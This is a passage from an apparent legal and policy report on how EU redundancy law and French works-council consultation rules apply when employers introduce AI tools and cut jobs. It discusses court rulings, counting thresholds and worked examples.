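The employers' objection is stronger against the ETUC's impact assessment, which every employer using algorithmic systems to manage staff would have to carry out, whatever its size. A small hotel with rota software could have to assess that software under safety law, data protection law and the new rules. Letting the hotel meet all three duties with one document would remove much of the problem. Parliament shares some of the employers' concern. It told the Commission to avoid overlapping laws and unnecessary burdens, and to test the effects on competitiveness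 and small firms before proposing anything.

The ETUC says the Commission's first consultation document gave no source for its claim that administrative burdens can delay restructuring and even lead to a company's closure. This is a fair criticism, and it also applies to German employers' complaints about months of delay.

### The Quality Jobs Act so far

Most of these proposals now depend on the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. On 4 December the Commission published a roadmap on job quality and opened the first consultation of unions and employers, which ran until 29 January 2026. At that stage the Act could still become either a single law or a package that was only partly legislative, according to Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting*.

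The European Commission's second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered five areas, including algorithmic management, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement. On algorithms, the Commission said it wanted to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect workers from excessive monitoring. In a statement carried by industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, the ETUC welcomed the choice of subjects but called the proposals "not ambitious enough". It objected in particular to the Commission leaving non-legislative options open. In a law firm's briefing from late August, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, Angene (2026) said it was still unclear whether all five areas would get new measures.

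Aloisi and De Stefano reported that by November, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped for adoption by the Commission in early December. Some unions expected to be disappointed. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reported that Finunions director Susanna Salovaara feared the political climate would weaken the rules.

The proposal had still not appeared on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building and woodworkers' unions. The workers' demands concerned subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections. The three union federations behind the rally said they would judge the Act by whether it contained binding rules on subcontracting and labour agencies, so algorithms compete with other issues for attention even within the union movement.

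No text of the Act has been published, so there are no articles on algorithmic management or restructuring to compare with Parliament's requests. After publication, Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive was adopted in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to put it into national law. On a similar timetable, the insurer's handlers would wait at least two years after the Act's adoption before they could count on any new rights.

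## When the duty to consult on collective redundancies begins

Until the EU adopts a Quality Jobs Act, the Collective Redundancies Directive remains the main EU law requiring employers to consult on job cuts before making them. Unions complain that employers have usually made the important decisions by the time this duty begins. Whether that is true of a particular AI project depends on how many people the employer expects to dismiss, over what period, and how firm its plans must be before it has to consult.

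### Which dismissals count

Article 1 of the directive, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998), lets each member state choose between two ways of counting:

- Over 30 days, the threshold is 10 dismissals at a site with 21 to 99 workers, 10% of the workforce at a site with 100 to 299, and 30 at anything larger.
- Over 90 days, the threshold is 20 dismissals at a site of any size.

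The insurer with 200 claims handlers reaches the threshold at 20 dismissals under either method of counting. But the threshold applies separately to each establishment, which roughly means each workplace, so cuts spread over many sites may not trigger the duty to consult. If a bank installs the same software in ten branches of 50 people and dismisses eight people in each, it cuts 80 jobs without reaching the threshold at any branch.

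British law is still based on the directive and sets the threshold at 20 dismissals at one workplace. In the UK government's *Make Work Pay consultation threshold for triggering collective redundancy obligations*, ministers accepted that some employers had made "vast numbers of redundancies" without having to consult collectively. The TUC, the British union confederation, says an additional trigger that counts redundancies across the whole organisation is due in 2027.

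Only some departures count towards the duty to consult. In his opinion of 11 June 2020, Advocate General Bobek advised the Court of Justice that a redundancy is a termination the worker neither sought nor agreed to. This can include cases where the employer imposes much worse terms for reasons unrelated to the individual, such as a large pay cut because software now does the skilled part of the job. Departures that the employer proposes and the worker accepts can also count if there are at least five actual redundancies.

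Ordinary resignations do not count, and neither do fixed-term contracts that run out. A call centre could therefore stop hiring, let its temporary contracts expire and use software to do the work of everyone who leaves. It might lose a third of its staff this way without having to consult under this directive.

### What the two sides must discuss

Article 2 requires an employer that is "contemplating collective redundancies" to begin consultations "in good time with a view to reaching an agreement". The consultations must cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals or soften their effects. The employer must also supply all relevant information and put the main facts in writing, including the reasons, the numbers, the period and any proposed criteria for choosing whom to dismiss.

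The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days later. Member states may let the authority shorten or extend that wait. (The European Court of Justice's *Sewel* (2025) and its companion case *Tomann* concern this notification.)

The directive sets no minimum length for the talks. Spanish law caps them at 30 days, and Finnish law around 2000 required at least six weeks for larger job cuts. Neither period is long enough to rethink a technology project that took a year to plan. Talks can deal with avoiding dismissals only if they start while the employer can still choose an alternative.

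### The Fujitsu Siemens factory

The leading case on the starting date is the European Court of Justice's *Akavan Erityisalojen Keskusliitto AEK & Ors* (2009), which Finnish unions brought against Fujitsu Siemens Computers. On 7 December 1999, executives of the Dutch parent company proposed giving up a factory in Finland. A week later, the parent's board supported the proposal but took no specific decision about the factory. The Finnish subsidiary offered the same day to consult its staff, and the talks ran from 20 December to 31 January.

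On 1 February the subsidiary's own board decided to end its Finnish operations, apart from computer sales. About 450 of its 490 employees lost their jobs. The unions argued that the parent had made the real decision on 14 December, before the talks began. The company replied that it could still have kept the factory, sold it or run it with a partner.

The judges saw dangers in starting too early or too late. Premature consultation could make restructuring less flexible, add paperwork and worry workers needlessly about their jobs. It would also achieve little, because the two sides cannot discuss how to avoid dismissals before they know the relevant facts. But if the talks began after a decision that made redundancies necessary, they "could not usefully involve any examination of conceivable alternatives".

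The court ruled that an employer must start consulting once it has made a strategic or business decision that forces it "to contemplate or to plan for collective redundancies". This relies on a fine distinction between a decision that forces the employer to think about redundancies and one that makes them unavoidable. Weeks may pass between the two decisions when they concern a factory, but a board buying software could make both in one meeting by approving a contract whose cost only makes sense if 60 people leave.

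The court also held that an employer cannot delay consultation because it lacks some of the required information. It can supply facts as they emerge, up to the end of the process. This should help workers in AI cases, since an employer may have a rough idea of the savings long before it has a list of posts to cut. The employer must also finish consulting before it terminates anyone's contract, as the court had already ruled in *Junk*.

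In March 2010, the Finnish Supreme Court ordered Fujitsu to pay the dismissed employees almost €3 million, according to vLex's *Collective Redundancies*.

*Akavan* also matters for companies whose AI plans come from a head office abroad. Under Article 2(4) of the directive, a subsidiary cannot excuse itself by saying that its parent made the decision or withheld the information. The duty to consult always falls on the company that employs the workers, but the court held that this duty arises only once the subsidiary that may have to make redundancies has been identified.

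A multinational that announces it will use AI to cut 5,000 posts worldwide may therefore not yet have to consult any of its European staff. Once it has chosen a subsidiary for the cuts, it should not take a decision that directly forces dismissals there until that subsidiary has finished consulting. If it does, the subsidiary bears the legal consequences. By the time it chooses the subsidiary, the group may already have decided how much to spend on AI and how much to save on staff.

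### Cuts that might pass the threshold

The next important case came from Spain, where a hotel company had 43 people at its head office in September 2019. Between August and December that year, the number of hotels it ran fell from 20 to seven. It agreed to hand over seven of them to another operator, which might need ten more office staff. The company asked its office staff whether they wanted to interview for those jobs, and nine of them moved.

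At the end of January 2020, the company dismissed nine of the 32 people who remained, one fewer than the Spanish threshold of ten dismissals in 90 days for a company of its size. Two of the nine sued, arguing that the company had encouraged the earlier departures to avoid collective consultation.

In *Resorts Mallorca Hotels International* (2024), the European Court of Justice held that an employer must consult from the moment it contemplates or plans job cuts that may exceed the threshold. The employer cannot first reduce the number by other means and consult only if the remaining dismissals still exceed the threshold.

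The judges thought that the decision to open negotiations over the seven hotels could itself have started the duty, but left the Spanish court to verify this. The company knew that the new operator would need about ten people for the extra work, so it could expect its own workload to fall by a similar amount. The judges also noted that finding staff jobs elsewhere is one of the aims of consultation. They did not decide whether the nine moves counted as dismissals, because their first answer made that unnecessary.

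Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. The Dutch law firm Houthoff wrote in *Consultation obligation from the time of collective redundancy plan* that the court had "once again confirmed" its position. That view had some basis, since the British firm Mills & Reeve had already concluded from rulings on Polish labour law that an employer "contemplates" redundancies when it decides on something likely to cause them, even if it cannot yet say how many. But HR Policy Global's *CJEU* (2024), written for employers, described the judgment as challenging the previous understanding, with consultation starting earlier in scenario planning.

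The Hugo Sinzheimer Institute, a labour law institute linked to the German unions, welcomed the ruling as clear and in line with earlier cases. It argued that German courts must now date the duty to consult from when an employer plans redundancies, even if the employer is still considering ways to avoid compulsory ones (HSI, 2024).

In *When to start consultations on a prospective and potential collective lay-off*, the Belgian employment lawyer De Koster called the ruling "quite surprising and unwelcome news for the business community". He objected that judges had speculated about what a company should have anticipated. He argued that almost any merger, outsourcing deal or reorganisation can go wrong and end in redundancies, so cautious employers might cause needless unrest by consulting on layoffs that never happen.

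False alarms do harm, as the court accepted in *Akavan*. But De Koster stretches the hotel ruling by suggesting that it might cover any transaction that could fail. The hotel company had given up 13 of its 20 hotels and had a good idea how much office work it would lose as a result. A company that merely risks a bad outcome is in a different position.

### Piloting, buying and forecasting

None of these cases involved AI, but the same rules apply when AI is the reason for the cuts. Stander, in *When AI costs jobs*, makes this point about British law, where an AI programme that affects whole teams can reach the threshold for collective consultation. It is harder to determine which step in an AI project counts as the strategic decision, and the judgments can be read in two ways.

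On a strict reading, the duty starts only when the employer itself intends to make redundancies or has a plan definite enough to discuss. Faegre Drinker's *Opinion of the Advocate General* (2009) gives this some support, reporting that the court's adviser in the Fujitsu case thought a measure likely to lead to redundancies did not automatically start the duty. On a generous reading, the duty starts with a business decision from which the employer should expect redundancies that may pass the threshold. The hotel judgment supports this reading.

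A **pilot** would not normally start the duty on either reading, because the employer may abandon the system and nobody yet knows how much work it can do. But it could if managers have already agreed to cut posts if the pilot succeeds. Stevens & Bolton's *Insolvency* (2026) describes a recent British ruling on an insolvent company. The tribunal held that a clear but provisional intention was enough, so a strategy of "sale if possible, closure if not" might trigger the duty. A plan to keep the staff if the pilot fails and dismiss them if it works looks quite similar, though the ruling does not bind courts in the EU.

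Whether a purchase triggers the duty depends on why the employer is buying the system. If it wants to answer customers faster with the same staff, it has no reason to contemplate redundancies. If it justified the price by the salaries it would save, its position is much closer to the hotel company's. The comparison is imperfect because a hotel's office work ends when the hotel goes, while an AI system may save far less work than the supplier promised. An employer could truthfully say in March that it did not know whether anyone would have to go. But the court asked only whether cuts might pass the threshold, so uncertainty about the final number does not by itself rule out the duty.

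A **headcount forecast** provides the numbers missing at the pilot stage, though it is not itself a decision, particularly if software produced it and managers have not yet accepted it. An employer that sees a forecast of 45 surplus staff, and has no other work for them, would struggle to deny that it is contemplating redundancies. Refusing to commission a forecast should not help the employer much, since the judges in the hotel case considered what the company could reasonably have expected.

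British law may give employers more time before they must consult. Personnel Today's *Collective redundancy ECJ ruling muddies the waters* pointed out that the directive applies when an employer contemplates dismissals, whereas the British duty applies when the employer proposes them.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Micro Focus Limited v James Mildenhall* (2025) shows how much planning can come first. In November 2021, managers at the software company showed staff a spreadsheet with a proposed outcome beside each name, such as continued employment or redundancy. The original tribunal found that the proposal to cut at least 45 jobs had crystallised only in early January 2022. (The company later won part of its appeal on other points.)

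### A site of 400

Suppose a company runs a customer service site with 400 staff. In January it pilots an AI agent that answers customers' questions, and in March it buys the system. In June it receives a forecast that it will need 45 fewer people, and it plans to dismiss 45 in September. These dismissals would meet both of the directive's thresholds, 30 dismissals in 30 days and 20 in 90 days.

On the strict reading, the duty starts in June at the earliest, because before then the company had chosen a tool but had not formed a plan about jobs. The company might argue that the forecast was only an analysis, and that the duty began a few weeks later, when managers adopted the figure of 45. The company must notify the authority by 2 August for the dismissals to take effect on 1 September, so the discussions could be over by the end of the summer.

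Representatives could still question the forecast in June. They could ask what happens to the calls that the AI agent gets wrong, or whether some of the 45 could retrain. They could also negotiate later departure dates and better severance pay, but they would have little chance of changing the contract with the supplier.

On the generous reading, the duty starts in March if the company bought the system to save on staff, or should have seen that the purchase might lead to the loss of 30 or more jobs (20 where the 90-day count applies). The hotel judgment supports an earlier date, when the company decided to open serious negotiations with the supplier. At that point, representatives could still ask for a shorter contract, a break clause or a limit on the kinds of calls the system handles.

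An earlier start would also give normal staff turnover more time to reduce the number of dismissals. If 15% of the staff leave in an ordinary year, about 30 will leave between March and September, half of them from June onward. By filling those jobs with employees who would otherwise be dismissed, the company could avoid up to 30 of the 45 dismissals if it began in March, but only up to about 15 if it began in June.

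Under the hotel judgment, March is the better answer for when the duty began if the company planned for fewer staff in its own papers. June is more plausible if the company didn't mention jobs in those papers and managers really did expect to keep everyone. Unfortunately, this gives a company some reason to leave headcount out of its business case. The court's test of what an employer could reasonably expect limits that tactic, but representatives would still need evidence.

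### Seventy-two dismissals in small rounds

Suppose the company dismisses six people every 30 days instead of 45 at once. After twelve rounds, it has dismissed 72 people, or 18% of the original staff. But it has dismissed no more than six in any 30 days and no more than 18 in any 90, so it has never reached either of the directive's thresholds.

*Marclean*, a Spanish case, concerned which period a court should use when counting dismissals. The worker lost her job on 31 May 2018. Later, 29 of her colleagues all handed in resignation letters on a single day. They left on 15 August, and another company hired them the next day. Spanish courts normally counted only the 90 days before a dismissal, which would have left the 29 out. Advocate General Bobek advised that any run of 30 or 90 consecutive days could count if it included the worker's own dismissal, whatever the employer had intended.

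The court ruled similarly that November. The period can be whichever contains the most relevant dismissals, according to the summary in the journal European Employment Law Cases, *ECJ 11 November 2020, Case C-300/19 (Marclean Technologies SLU), Collective Redundancies* (2020). So if the company dismisses 15 people on 25 June and 15 more on 5 July, it cannot treat June and July separately. But this does not help the 72, because even the 90 days with the most dismissals contain only 18.

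The threshold varies by country. In Germany, a site with 60 to 499 employees reaches it by dismissing 10% of them or more than 25 people within 30 days, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dismissal law and termination procedure under German law* (2022). At a site of 400, that means 26 people, slightly fewer than under the directive. The threshold is much lower at smaller German sites. Eurofound's *Germany* (2015) puts it at more than five redundancies in 30 days for employers with more than 20 workers, so six dismissals would be enough at a site of 50.

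| Count | Threshold for 400 staff | 45 dismissals in September | Six every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, 30-day option | 30 | Reached | Not reached (6) |
| Directive, 90-day option | 20 | Reached | Not reached (18) |
| Germany, 30 days | 26 | Reached | Not reached (6) |
| Spain, 90 days | 30 | Reached | Not reached (18) |
| Netherlands, three months | 20 | Reached | Can be reached (24) |

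The Dutch result depends on the dates of the rounds. Houthoff gives the threshold as 20 posts within three months. July to September has 92 days, so rounds on 1 July, 31 July, 30 August and 29 September would put 24 dismissals into the same three months. A Dutch company could stay below the threshold by waiting a few more days between rounds.

Spain also has a rule against evasion. If an employer makes dismissals below the threshold in successive 90-day periods to get around the law, and has no new grounds for them, the new dismissals are void. This could protect people in the later rounds. But the employer might argue that each round had a new ground because it followed a software update that let the AI agent handle another type of call.

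German staff may also be able to get a social plan, which is an agreement to compensate them. Taylor Wessing lists separate thresholds for these plans. At a site of 400, the works council can insist on one once the employer is dismissing 60 people. The thresholds have no 30-day limit, so the council could argue that twelve rounds under one redundancy plan should count together. The 72 might then get a social plan even though they would not get consultation under the directive. The 45 would get consultation, but 45 dismissals are too few for the council to insist on a social plan.

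Workers could also use the hotel judgment. Suppose managers saw in June that they needed 72 fewer people and only later decided to spread the dismissals over a year. In June they were planning cuts that might pass the threshold, so the duty had arguably already begun. Spreading the cuts would then resemble the hotel company's interviews, because both kept the number down before anyone consulted the staff. None of these cases settles the point, and representatives would need to find out what managers had planned in June.

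The argument fails if the company never planned 72 dismissals, but gave an AI system a little more work each month and dismissed a few people each time the system did well. The general duty to consult when jobs are under threat, under Directive 2002/14/EC, could still apply, because it has no minimum number of dismissals. But the company would not have to notify a public authority or wait 30 days before the dismissals took effect.

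An employer that expands its use of AI can also cross the threshold without expecting to. It might dismiss 15 people on 1 June, expecting no more cuts, and another 15 on 20 June because the system did better than expected. Under *Marclean*, all 30 count as collective redundancies. But the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in the British case that *Marclean* concerns how to count dismissals, not when an employer is "contemplating" them. On that view, the employer had no duty to consult collectively on the first 15 dismissals if it honestly expected to stop there.

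Bobek put more weight on the result. He wrote that the directive applies once the number reaches the threshold, whatever the employer intended. His approach protects the first 15 better, but it is hard to see how the company could have consulted in good time about dismissals it did not expect.

### When there is nobody to consult

Even a duty to consult that begins early enough does little for staff who have no representatives. In *Brink's Cash Solutions* (European Court of Justice, 2023), a Romanian cash transport company decided to cut 128 posts during the pandemic. The term of its workers' representatives had expired on 23 April 2020, and the staff had not elected new ones. The company notified the authorities in mid-May and scheduled the dismissals to start on 19 May. It did not consult representatives or inform the affected workers individually.

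One of the 128 argued that the company should have consulted its workers directly. The court held that the directive does not require this, because individual workers may want different things from the workforce as a whole and have no mandate to speak for it. Lawmakers had also considered requiring employers to give the same information directly to workers in workplaces with fewer than 50 staff and no representatives, but did not adopt the proposal.

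The ruling does require governments to make sure that workers can appoint representatives and do not go without them for reasons beyond their control. The Romanian court therefore had to examine whether the country's two-year limit on representatives' terms left workers unprotected if they could not hold an election. If national law falls short and a court cannot interpret it differently, a worker may be able to claim compensation from the state.

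If staff at the site of 400 were free to elect representatives but never did, they might have no right to consultation under the directive in either March or June. National law may protect them better. If it does not, they would have to organise an election after hearing about the plan, which would leave little time for talks. Romanian law, for example, gives representatives only ten days from the employer's notice to propose ways of avoiding redundancies. Staff who want a say over an AI project should ideally have representatives in place before the pilot.

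### Whom the timing rules favour

Workers have a fairly strong case when an employer plans one large cut and its own documents link that cut to an AI purchase. Under the hotel judgment, the employer cannot wait until the final number of redundancies is certain. Clyde & Co's *AI-driven transformation and workforce restructuring in the UK* (2026), written by lawyers who advise employers, also recommends considering early which roles AI may affect and how to manage consultation, rather than treating AI as solely a technology project.

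Proving when the duty began is harder, because the employer usually holds the documents that show what managers expected and when. In the Micro Focus case, the company's witnesses could not give useful evidence about how many redundancies it had proposed, and the original tribunal relied on an employee's evidence about a spreadsheet. Court cases also take a long time. The Fujitsu workers waited about ten years for their award, and the Spanish hotel workers waited four years just for the Court of Justice to rule on when the duty started. Both decisions came too late for consultation to save the jobs.

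On balance, the timing rules favour employers, especially those that introduce AI gradually or spread the cuts over many sites. An earlier trigger would help the 45 people the company plans to dismiss in September, but not most of the 72, whose dismissals never add up to a collective redundancy. They would need a longer counting period. If dismissals were counted over twelve months, the 72 would pass every threshold in the table.

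The ETUC's proposed duty to consult on investment and restructuring decisions could cover these workers in another way. So could national rules that require consultation when an employer introduces new technology, whether or not it plans to dismiss anyone.

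## French rulings on consulting before an AI tool is introduced

French law requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult the CSE, the elected works council, before introducing new technology. The duty comes from Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code and applies even if the employer plans no dismissals. At the customer service site of 400, a French employer would have had to consult about the AI agent whether the employer later cut 45 jobs at once, cut 72 in small rounds or kept everyone. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the employer also must not implement the project during the consultation.

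Several employers have argued that their AI tools fell outside this rule. Since February 2025, judges have mostly disagreed.

### What the Labour Code requires

Article L. 2312-8, quoted in the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), requires employers to consult on subjects including measures that affect the size of the workforce, the introduction of new technologies, and any important change to working conditions or health and safety. Article L. 2312-38 also requires them to consult before deciding to use any technique that can monitor employees' activity, but only to provide information about automated personnel management in general. A French insurer would therefore have to consult on a tool that scores its claims handlers even if the technology was not new.

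Before giving its opinion, the CSE must get precise written information, enough time to study it and a reasoned reply to its comments. The employer may reject the opinion if it explains why, so the CSE lacks the veto that German works councils have over monitoring technology.

If an employer skips the consultation, the CSE can go to an urgent-applications judge (*juge des référés*), who can order provisional measures to stop an obvious breach of the law. In November 2024 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, confirmed that the judge may order the missing consultation and suspend the employer's project until the consultation is complete, which is a stronger remedy than the EU minimum. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) cites that ruling as treating suspension as an appropriate remedy under Directive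 2002/14/EC.

### Nanterre and Créteil

The first AI case came before the court in Nanterre, near Paris. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a law firm's commentary for employers, a company told its CSE in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The CSE repeatedly asked to be consulted and sued in June. The company began a consultation in September, but staff were using the tools before the CSE had given its opinion. The company said it was only testing them.

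On 14 February 2025, more than a year after the CSE first heard of the project, the judge rejected that explanation. A company may need a simple experiment before it can present a developed plan, but this trial had become "a first implementation" of the tools. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation closed.

AI systems are often expensive, and a company may need to check their benefits before committing itself, according to the employment law journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025). The journal raised the question of whether consultation should come before the trial or at the end. Consulting at the end would give the CSE measured results to discuss, but perhaps too late to change much. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Nanterre order might require consultation only after the first concrete experiments, which leaves it unclear how the order applies to very limited tests.

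The next ruling, from Créteil on 15 July 2025, concerned a trade-press publisher. Its tools could improve the style of articles, transcribe recordings, summarise texts and draft articles from the transcripts. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the company had introduced them without involving the CSE and had repeatedly refused to negotiate a framework for using AI. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, but let the company's working groups on AI continue.

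The judge reasoned that AI was plainly a new technology and that its use in the press was likely to affect staff working conditions. CMS describes this as the first time a French judge had expressly applied the words "new technologies" in Article L. 2312-8 to an AI tool.

### Two tools at France Télévisions

On 2 September 2025, the Paris court treated differently two tools that the public broadcaster France Télévisions had introduced without consultation. One was a new version of Raiponse, a chatbot that had answered employees' HR questions since 2022. The other, MedIAGen, gave staff secure access to commercial generative AI tools and let them build assistants to automate everyday tasks. About 800 people had used MedIAGen since the second quarter of 2024, and the company planned to open it to everyone.

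The judge allowed France Télévisions to keep using the new version of Raiponse. It ran on a large language model instead of older language software, and the CSE feared that a wrong answer might lead employees to give up their rights. But the judge noted that the old version had been right only about 85% of the time, so this risk already existed. France Télévisions had also consulted the CSE on the first version, and the judge thought the second mainly added subjects and documents.

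MedIAGen was different because the company had never consulted on it. France Télévisions argued that staff already used AI websites at work, that the platform only made this safer, and that nobody had to use it. The judge relied on the company's presentations, in which it promised greater operational efficiency and described the assistants staff could build. Staff would also have to take training before getting access, which would spread the technology further. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the roll-out, with a penalty of €1,500 per day of non-compliance.

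The distinction makes more sense if the question is whether the CSE had already had a chance to discuss the tool. It is hard to defend on technical grounds, because putting a large language model into a chatbot is arguably a bigger technical change than building an interface to tools that staff already use.

The judge also compared the current law with the version in force until 2018, which required consultation on "important" technology projects that were likely to affect employment, qualifications, pay, training or working conditions. The current article mentions new technologies without those requirements, so the judge held that a possible effect on workers was enough to require consultation.

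Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, disputed this in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. He argued that the reform dropped the list of effects because it merged two committees that had each dealt with some of them, not to make consultation unconditional. In his view, the CSE still has to show a foreseeable risk, and the judge had acted on mere suspicion even though 800 people had used the platform long enough to reveal any effects.

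Loiseau's history of the reform is plausible, but his point about the 800 users also counts against France Télévisions, which was better placed than the CSE to find out how the tool had changed those users' work. Under a strict burden of proof, representatives would have to know a good deal about a system before they could insist on the consultation meant to inform them about it.

### New software for old tasks

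CS Group, an IT company with 2,241 employees, had a program called Whoz that recorded employees' skills and generated their CVs. Only two business units used it. When the licence was about to expire in 2025, the company decided to replace Whoz with two programs, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. It informed its CSE of the decision but did not consult it. The company paused the roll-out while the court in Nanterre considered the case.

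CS Group had a fairly good argument that it was introducing nothing new. The judge accepted that Whoz already used AI and that the new programs' functions did not go substantially further. But the minutes of a CSE meeting showed that the company planned to use the programs quite differently. They would cover all staff, and managers would use the data in annual reviews, to assess people and to assign them to projects. The company told the court that staff could choose whether to use the programs, but the minutes described their adoption as "inevitable".

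On 29 January 2026 the judge therefore ordered a consultation and suspended both programs until it was complete, with a penalty of €500 a day for breach of either order. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* objects that what the judge treated as a "new technology" was not really new. The term does fit awkwardly, and the statute's reference to working conditions might have been a simpler basis for the same result. But the result is sensible, because software matters much more to an employee when it is used in her appraisal than when it writes a CV for a client.

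### A trial of Copilot

Two weeks later, on 10 February, the court in Paris ruled for an employer. The company was running a four-month trial of Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, for staff who volunteered. The CSE had appointed an expert to examine the trial, claiming that it was an important change to working conditions or to health and safety.

According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the judge disagreed because the company was still experimenting and had not yet decided to deploy the assistant. The judge also found that the effect on working conditions was very limited, because the project did not target particular tasks or jobs or change how the company organised work. The judge considered the CSE's fears of more intense work and job losses hypothetical, and added that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health.

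The CSE had not based its case on the introduction of new technology, which Article L. 2312-8 lists separately from important changes. CMS thinks the CSE would have lost on that ground too, because no foreseeable effect on staff had emerged. That is less certain, because the same court had required little evidence of effects in the France Télévisions case, but the short trial would still have been a problem for the CSE.

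### The Paris Court of Appeal

The Paris Court of Appeal's judgment of 21 May 2026 is the most authoritative of these decisions. A specialist media company had adopted a policy on tools such as ChatGPT and put its own editorial assistant on the intranet, which could transcribe recordings, correct or rephrase texts and suggest headlines. Flichy Grangé doesn't name the company, but its description matches the Créteil publisher closely enough that this may be the same dispute on appeal.

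The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if competitors already use it or some employees have started using AI on their own initiative. If informal use counted, an employer could wait for staff to adopt ChatGPT themselves and then say that its official tool was not new. The court suspended the AI tools until the consultation was complete.

The judgment left some doubt about how much effect a tool must have to require consultation. The court found that the assistant was likely to have a significant impact on working conditions and on the nature and volume of employees' tasks, so it did not need to decide whether a small or merely possible effect would be enough. The Court of Cassation does not appear to have ruled on consultation over an AI tool. According to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026), the union CFE-CGC filed a formal dispute notice at the Paris transport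 operator on 30 September, alleging that the operator had failed to consult elected representatives on AI.

### When a pilot needs a consultation

Whether a trial requires consultation depends more on whether the employer has really left the decision to adopt the tool open than on whether the trial is called a "pilot". A short trial with volunteers and an end date can probably go ahead without consultation, but one that has run for months and looks like ordinary use probably requires it. CMS recommends telling the CSE about a test in advance anyway, and some recent collective agreements require this.

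Making a tool optional helps an employer much less once the trial period is over. The judge suspended the roll-out of MedIAGen even though it was optional. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a tool if their managers encourage it or use its data to assess them, as CS Group planned to do.

Whether an employer must consult seems to depend mostly on its plans for the tool. A general assistant that helps some people write emails may not require consultation during a pilot, whereas a tool for editing articles changes a large part of an editor's job. Judges have found much of their evidence of these plans in employers' presentations and in minutes of meetings with the CSE. Representatives who ask at an early meeting how managers will use a tool may therefore get an answer that helps them later in court.

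The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris explained that a company must consult before any management decision definite enough to affect how it is organised, even if the details come later. A complex project may also need a consultation before each major decision. If the customer service company were French, it could probably let 20 volunteers try the AI agent in a three-month trial starting in January without consulting. Routing all of one department's calls through the agent without consulting would be much riskier. If the company has decided to use the agent in daily work, it should consult before buying the system in March, even if it expects to keep all its staff.

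The French rule would also make it matter less whether the company's duty under EU redundancy law began in March or only in June.

### The right to an expert

Few CSE members can judge from a supplier's brochure how an AI system will change people's work. Article L. 2315-94 lets the CSE appoint an accredited expert when the employer plans an important change to working conditions or to health and safety. The expert can ask for technical documents and estimate the effect on workloads. According to Mondaq, an ordinary consultation delays a project by about one month, and a consultation with an expert delays it by about two.

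Courts have been more cautious about experts than about consultation itself. In the Copilot case, the CSE lost its claim to be consulted because of the dispute over the expert. In the CS Group case, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre suspended the software but would not order the company to cooperate with the expert, because the CSE had to request that through a separate fast-track procedure. The France Télévisions judge also refused to order the company to hand over a long list of documents, because the consultation had not yet begun and the CSE could not yet complain that it lacked information.

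A CSE may therefore have to win one case to be consulted and another to learn how the tool works. Going to court for missing information does not automatically extend the deadline for the CSE's opinion, although a judge can grant more time.

The right to an expert is weaker still in small-scale redundancies. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) concerned Konbini, a digital media company that planned to dismiss nine people, including a quarter of its journalists. The case did not involve AI. The CSE appointed an expert because it feared the remaining journalists would be overworked. The court upheld the cancellation of the appointment because Konbini had not yet planned any new organisation for the expert to examine.

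The court also held that the dispute over the expert did not suspend the deadline for the redundancy consultation. When a company consults on fewer than ten dismissals in 30 days, the law does not provide for an expert and gives the CSE at most a month to deliver its opinion. The law therefore treated Konbini's CSE as consulted when the month ended, although it had spent that time waiting for a court to decide on its expert. An employer that introduces AI could benefit from this rule if it announces a few job cuts and says little about how the remaining staff will work.

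### The sub-editors at Infopro

In May 2026 Infopro Digital, a trade-press group, announced that it would cut all 19 sub-editor posts across its 26 publications and replace them with AI. Sub-editors correct, check and lay out articles. The company opened a redundancy plan a few days later and only then first demonstrated the tool, according to *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (Bouvines, 2026), which gives the union side's account. A union delegate who attended the demonstration said that the rewriting function had made an article longer and that the fact-checking function only highlighted facts. Infopro was still testing the tool and had offered other jobs to 12 of the 19 sub-editors.

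A law requiring consultation before new technology is introduced should have helped here, because the case for the redundancies depended on what the tool could do. If the CSE had first studied the tool and its test results, it could have debated with Infopro how many sub-editors the publications still needed. Infopro instead began the redundancy process before anyone knew how many were needed.

The CSE at Gisi, the subsidiary that publishes *L'Usine nouvelle* and *LSA*, sued in July. Citing an expert's report, it argued that the remaining journalists would face heavier workloads and that the quality of their work would fall. Management had admitted that people would still need to check the AI's output, but the CSE said nobody had measured how much time this would take. It also said the company had treated very different publications alike.

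On 15 September the court in Créteil suspended the reorganisation and the dismissal of Gisi's eight sub-editors. Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026) gives the same date and number. Paquette (2026), in *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA*, reported that the judge also ordered tests under real working conditions. Gisi must produce trial issues to find out which of the sub-editors' tasks the tool can take over. If it doesn't comply, it faces a penalty of €8,000 a day for up to three months. The judge refused to award damages.

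This order goes further than most earlier ones, which required employers to hold a discussion but not to check their forecasts. It seems to rest on the CSE's evidence that the company had assessed the risks to employees' health badly, not just on a missing consultation. That probably explains why Gisi's CSE succeeded where Konbini's had failed, even though both companies planned fewer than ten dismissals. Infopro had said which tasks the AI would take over, so the expert had an actual reorganisation to examine.

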